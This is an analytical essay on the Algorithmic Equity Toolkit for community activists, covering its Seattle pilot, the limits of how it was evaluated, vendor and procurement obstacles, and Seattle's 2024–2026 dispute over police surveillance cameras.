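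The session lasted one hour. Team members described the background and design process, then used slides to introduce each of the four tools in less than a minute. For the rest of the hour, participants applied the toolkit to technologies the team had chosen in advance, and the team asked everyone to explain their thinking aloud. There were three cases, each with a short introduction on slides:

- the risk assessment tools that courts use before trial;
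- the facial recognition application of Clearview AI, a company that built its database from photos on the internet;
- a COVID contact tracing app that a local university had developed.

Krafft and colleagues report that participants were "readily able" to apply the toolkit to all three, and that people with varied technical backgrounds found it accessible. Most said the questionnaire was very useful for their policy work. Others liked the flowchart and were surprised by how many more technologies they now recognized as decision systems. Two people working on state policy campaigns said the materials would inform their lobbying of the legislature, and one person planned to share the toolkit.

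This is encouraging evidence that activists could understand the toolkit quickly and thought it would help them. But the paper gives no attendance figure, so it is unclear how many people "most attendees" represents. The pilot had no comparison group, and the team does not report checking whether participants' conclusions were correct or following up to see whether anyone had used the toolkit.

The exercise was also easier than a real audit. Participants received a summary of each technology, while a resident usually has to search for that information. All three technologies would probably count as decision systems under the flowchart, so nobody had to rule one out. A plate reader would have been a harder test because its algorithm is less obvious. No official answered the questions, so participants did not have to judge the quality of the answers. Each case also received less than 20 minutes,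 even with the introductions included.

People may also have held back criticism because they were speaking in front of colleagues at a meeting run by the toolkit's publisher. The team asked which parts were least valuable, but the paper reports no answers. It also reports no specific comments on the worksheet or the system map. The team created both after the August panels, so it is unclear what activists outside the project thought of them.

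The students had tried a more informative test in 2019. They surveyed advocates about how well they understood automated decision systems and how comfortable they were raising the subject with public officials. After the advocates reviewed the toolkit, a second survey tested whether they understood more and felt more comfortable testifying. Neither the students' account of these surveys nor the 2021 paper reports any results. Even good results would have been hard to interpret, because the students revised the toolkit between one group's surveys and the next group's.

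This gap is common. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) analyzed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools for addressing ethical problems in AI. Most of the evaluations examined usability, or how easily people can use a tool, while few examined effectiveness, or whether using the tool causes the outcome its designers want. Companies had created 15 of the 27 tools, and the sample was not representative, but the distinction applies equally well to a toolkit for activists. The Seattle pilot was a small usability test. For the AEKit, effectiveness would mean that residents found problems they would otherwise have missed, or that officials gave better answers or changed a rule.

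Seattle would be a good place to test this, because each Surveillance Impact Report must include every public comment and the department's responses. Researchers could give the toolkit to some groups before a comment period and not to others, then compare the groups' questions and count how many received a specific answer. Ideally, they would choose the groups at random, since groups that seek out a toolkit may already be better prepared.

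### What the authors think the process achieved

Krafft and colleagues suggest that their most important contribution, more than the pilot, may be a shared understanding among civil rights lawyers, technology experts and people whom surveillance has targeted. They reject the "deficit model," the idea that the public simply lacks knowledge that experts should supply. In their view, technologists and policy experts also have to learn from people who live with a system's effects.

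The authors found that the quickest way to connect these groups was to take a prototype to each one and revise it before meeting the next. This caused confusion at first because the groups thought about the technologies so differently. A common understanding emerged only after several rounds, and the authors call it "incomplete and provisional." They expect reaching a full understanding with any community would take many years.

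The researchers clearly learned something from activists, since they changed the tools' intended users, vocabulary and length after activists objected. There is less evidence that activists came to understand the technology better, though the unpublished survey results might have shown this.

### Later use

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, lists the AEKit as a set of activities for community groups. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) describes it as a resource for activists and community advocates. Neither is an example of activists using it. There appears to be no public record of a group using the AEKit in a hearing, a comment period or a campaign, including the two state campaigns that came up in the pilot. Activists may still have used it, since a resident who takes a question from the sheet to a public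 meeting has no reason to mention where it came from.

A study of a similar method gives some support to the idea behind the questionnaire. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), community members with no auditing expertise received guided questions and a structured list of possible harms, and identified concrete harms from their own experience. But they worked with hypothetical scenarios, and the study leaves for future work how such findings could enter existing government processes.

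*FairFare* (2025) provides a clearer record of use than the AEKit pilot, which recorded only what people intended to do. Its researchers spent 18 months working with a Colorado labor union on a tool that collects data from rideshare drivers. The union had an immediate reason to want the data because it was preparing to introduce two bills on rideshare and delivery work in the 2024 legislative session. The paper reports that rideshare labor organizers are actively using the tool, though this report also comes from the tool's developers.

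## Who should be able to question public algorithms

The AEKit rests on a view about who should hold public algorithms to account. The argument has four steps.

1. Most tools for responsible AI are for the people who build it. Developers use them privately to check a dataset or a model. Krafft and colleagues call this "closed-door compliance" and say that companies too often deal with government mainly to reduce their own legal risk.
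2. When a government uses an algorithm, its choice is a matter of public policy. Krafft and co-authors wrote in the 2019 preprint that democratic governments must answer to the public for the tools they use to "manage and control the population."
3. The people whom the algorithm affects therefore need a way to question officials. The team found policy toolkits for companies and officials, and educational toolkits for communities, but knew of none that helped communities take part in policy on algorithms.
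4. Each community should use the answers to reach its own position, which may be to refuse the technology.

The argument needs the most support where it moves from public accountability to questioning by residents, because someone could agree that governments must answer to the public and still want council members and inspectors to ask the questions. The best evidence against relying on officials is the authors' earlier finding that Seattle employees overlooked algorithms in technologies they had to report on. Council members who rely on those reports will probably overlook the same algorithms, but a specialist inspector could find them. The case for residents therefore also depends on the claim that people whom surveillance has targeted know things specialists don't. The design process gives this claim some support, since it was advocates who raised the use of license plate readers at houses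 of worship.

Private compliance and public policy also overlap more than the argument suggests. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. If a city buys its software, the vendor's private testing may be the only testing done. Residents can't get evidence of accuracy that nobody has produced, so public questioning can add to internal checks but can't replace them.

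### An open decision, or defiance?

Krafft and colleagues left the choice of policy to each community, yet they end the paper by describing the future they want as "defiance rather than compliance." This is an odd description for a toolkit that helps residents question algorithms, since they might approve of an algorithm after hearing the answers.

The two statements are consistent if residents are defying a procedure in which companies and agencies make decisions between themselves. Residents could do that without opposing every technology. The authors describe their politics as "agonistic," meaning they regard open conflict between opponents as a healthy part of democracy. On this reading, a group that questions the police for an hour and then supports the cameras has used the toolkit properly.

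The questionnaire treats a missing answer as a reason to consider rejecting a technology, which puts the burden of proof on the government. The authors also hope for change toward "social equity, accountability, or abolition," a list that doesn't include approval. Putting the burden on the government is reasonable for police technology, since officers can detain people and nobody can opt out of a street camera. It is harder to defend for a program that finds families who qualify for food aid but haven't applied, because refusing that program would also hurt people.

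### Answers without action

Officials can answer every question without changing anything. Meg Young, one of the AEKit's three lead authors, later worked on a case that shows this problem. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a pilot in San José, California, in which the city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle. Companies used the images to train software to detect objects including potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in.

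Researchers at Data & Society were already working with the city's privacy office to help community organizations assess the pilot. Residents worried that the city would use the system to penalize homeless people instead of helping them find housing. A front-page article in *The Guardian* then raised many of the same concerns, and after a fierce public reaction the city shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety. Young and Kneese conclude that impact assessments rarely contain anything that compels an organization to act, and that organizations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented concerns.

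The assessment may still have mattered, because road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the sessions, which gave the city an alternative when it needed one. Young and Kneese recommend alliances with journalists but warn that these can conflict with the close partnership assessors need to get access to a system. Unlike the San José researchers, AEKit users who question an agency from outside have no such partnership to protect, so they can take a bad answer straight to a reporter. In Seattle, departments must respond to comments in writing, so the reporter can quote the answer. Questions therefore work best when activists use them to apply other kinds of pressure, and a group without access to the press, the courts or a sympathetic council member may get little from them.

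### When the vendor has the answers

Officials also can't share information that vendors never gave them. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had refused to say whether they would train their models on city data, or to break down accuracy by demographic group. One city struggling to reach a vendor learned that its contract allowed only five support calls. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared.

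Many purchases also skip the stage at which the public might ask about them. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without competitive bidding. Employees buy cheap subscriptions with a purchasing card, accept free or donated software, or adopt a contract that another government negotiated. One technology manager said it was hard even to know about cheaper tools before departments bought them. Residents have little chance of questioning a system that the city's own technology staff haven't heard of. The study relied on interviews, mostly in larger cities, and did not count purchases, so it can't show what share of AI cities acquire this way.

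Questions from the public can give officials more leverage over vendors. In one city, policy required a review of every AI purchase. When a vendor told the technology director that basic performance information was "proprietary," she refused to buy the product. Reviewers elsewhere could not block purchases, which went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. Residents could press for the stronger rule. The AEKit's system map directs attention to vendors, but none of the sample questions in the 2021 paper is about the contract. A group could usefully ask what the vendor must disclose, whether it can add features without permission, and how the city can end the contract.

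### What a toolkit leaves out

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* raises a different worry, that toolkits narrow people's idea of what ethical work is. It analyzes 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of which had technology companies among their creators. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when they described fairness as a social problem. A developer could learn to measure bias but would get little help with involving affected people or dealing with a manager who wanted to ship the product anyway.

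The AEKit is one of the 27 toolkits, and the researchers repeatedly name it as an exception. It emphasizes nontechnical work, is meant for community groups, and relies on outside pressure rather than on a developer's good intentions, so their main criticism does not apply to it. Its inclusion is only weak evidence that people use it, because the researchers selected toolkits using indirect signs of use, such as search rankings, and could not confirm adoption.

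Another of their criticisms does apply. People may stop seeing a problem as legitimate if the toolkit leaves it out. A group in a city without Seattle's privacy policies, for example, might treat the printed sheet as complete and never ask about privacy. The team foresaw this in 2019, writing that it did not want to suggest it had covered every harm. Users can add their own questions, but only if they realize something is missing.

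### Who shows up, and in which city

Giving residents a voice does not determine which residents use it. Krafft and co-authors raised this danger in 2019, in a warning about wealthier communities and environmental review. They considered the problem unfixable for now because environmental review had been in place for four or five decades. The 2021 paper does not repeat the warning.

Something similar could happen with algorithms. Suppose a city uses software to choose sites for homeless shelters. A well-off neighborhood association could ask about error rates, data and oversight until the city gave up on the nearest site. Each question might be reasonable, but nobody would have asked what happens to the people who need a bed. Poorer groups also face higher barriers to taking part. Data & Society advises cities that hold in-person sessions to provide interpreters and childcare and to pay community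 organizations. Activists who organize their own meetings have to fund these things themselves.

The AEKit's defenders can fairly reply that asking a question gives nobody the power to delay a project, but this same weakness let San José's officials hear residents' concerns without acting on them. Giving residents' questions more force would also make the process more attractive to capture. Reserving places for affected communities is a partial safeguard, and Seattle's surveillance working group does this for most of its seats. However, this only works if people fill the seats, and the group appeared to have only one active member in February 2024, according to Sundberg (2024) in *Harrell Plans Hasty Rollout of Massive Surveillance Expansion*.

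The toolkit may not work outside Seattle. A city without a surveillance ordinance may have no list of technologies to start from and no official who has to respond. Krafft and colleagues argue that the toolkit can bring some of Seattle's advantages to other cities because it presumes a direct encounter between the public and its representatives. The toolkit can't create such encounters, but other cities hold them. Sundberg reports that Dayton, Ohio, held 13 public sessions on crime-center software alone. Where there are no such meetings, activists might use a budget hearing or a public records request. The toolkit's questions about errors and reuse of data would need little change, though the team's own lesson about local materials suggests that a group should still adapt them.

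### Seattle's police cameras, 2024 to 2026

Seattle has since tested the public-comment route that the AEKit's designers had in mind. There is no record of anyone using the toolkit in this dispute, so the outcome is not evidence for or against it.

In February 2024, the administration of then-mayor Bruce Harrell released draft Surveillance Impact Reports for three police technologies: street cameras, gunshot detectors, and software for a real-time crime center, where staff combine live video with other data. Residents had 25 days to comment and could attend two meetings. Sundberg reports that speaker after speaker at the first meeting opposed the technologies and asked the city to slow down. The ACLU of Washington also objected to the short schedule.

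The reports did contain evidence that residents could have used to question the cameras. The city wanted cameras to help with gun violence, human trafficking and persistent felony crime. But according to Sundberg, the only study cited in the camera report found cameras most effective at deterring vehicle and property crime. The council approved the pilot anyway, without the working group's support, and Harrell signed the legislation in October 2024, according to the Seattle Mayor's Office (2025). The crime center opened in April 2025 with 62 police cameras, and that fall the city decided to expand into three more areas.

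Opponents got another chance with the election of Katie Wilson, who had run for mayor on an anti-surveillance platform. In March 2026 she paused the expansion but left the existing cameras on, and she commissioned the Policing Project at New York University (NYU) to audit the risks to civil rights. PubliCola's *Wilson “Pauses” Police Camera Surveillance Expansion But Keeps Existing Cameras On* (2026) reported that she was inclined to go ahead with the expansion if the auditors raised no major concerns about data privacy. According to The Urbanist, she also had the city turn off all its license plate readers until they complied with the new state law on them. The working group had criticized the readers years earlier, but it took a binding law to get them turned off, at least for a time.

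Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera ‘pause’ as unjustified* (2026) credited the crime center with helping to solve at least 561 violent crime cases in less than a year. In October, however, two reports found serious lapses. According to Sundberg's *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (2026), the crime center had been streaming traffic cameras without authorization, and there had been federal access to the transportation department's camera data.

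The NYU auditors published their report on November 9, 2026. According to Barnett (2026), in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*, they found only "thin" evidence that watching everyone in a public place helps police solve or prevent crime. They warned that outsiders could obtain footage with a subpoena or an anonymous records request. They recommended that police get a warrant before searching old footage to trace a person's movements.

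The next day, Wilson announced that the expansion would go ahead. She adopted some of the recommendations but left the warrant requirement out of her announcement. She said that police did not use the system to track people in this way, and promised to shut the cameras down for at least 60 days if law enforcement requested data that the city could not legally refuse. KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026) reported that the city would spend several months working out how long police could keep video and who could see it. Sundberg's *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (2026) reported that civil rights groups called the decision a betrayal of her campaign promises.

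Residents' objections did not stop the cameras, but that alone doesn't show that the process failed, because elected officials can reasonably reject objections after hearing them. Wilson also spoke of grieving families who wanted the police to solve crimes. A fairer test is whether officials answered the objections. On data sharing, Wilson made a specific commitment that residents can hold her to. On effectiveness, she acknowledged that no controlled experiment had shown that the cameras work, and relied on her conversations with police staff and officers. The AEKit's designers wanted residents to ask for evidence from outside the manufacturer, and an agency's confidence in its own system isn't independent evidence either.

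### Asking questions and gathering evidence

The NYU audit also shows what investigators can learn by examining an agency's figures. In their 2025 statistics, police credited the crime center with assisting in 17 homicide cases and helping to close 10 of them. Barnett reports that the auditors found police counted any action by a crime-center analyst as support, even checking one camera and seeing nothing useful. So it's impossible to tell from the figures how many of the 10 cases detectives would have closed without the center. The same is true of the 561 violent crime cases if police counted them the same way.

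A resident would have done well to ask what "helping" meant, but would have had to suspect the definition first and then get a candid reply. Auditors can compare the claim with the records behind it. But the mayor commissioned this audit, and it had limits that residents might not have chosen. The auditors did not analyze cybersecurity, and they left out the plate readers because the city had turned them off. Residents can raise either subject at any meeting.

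Communities can also collect evidence themselves, as the Colorado drivers did with *FairFare*. This is easier for drivers, who have records of their own trips, than for people whom police cameras have filmed, but residents can still document what happens to them. In a hypothetical case, a community group confirms 12 wrongful stops in a year after false plate-reader alerts. This shows that the errors happen but not how often. To estimate the rate, the group has to ask the police for the total number of alerts. If there were 4,000 that year, at least 0.3% of alerts led to a wrongful stop. The true share could be much higher, because many drivers would never report a stop.
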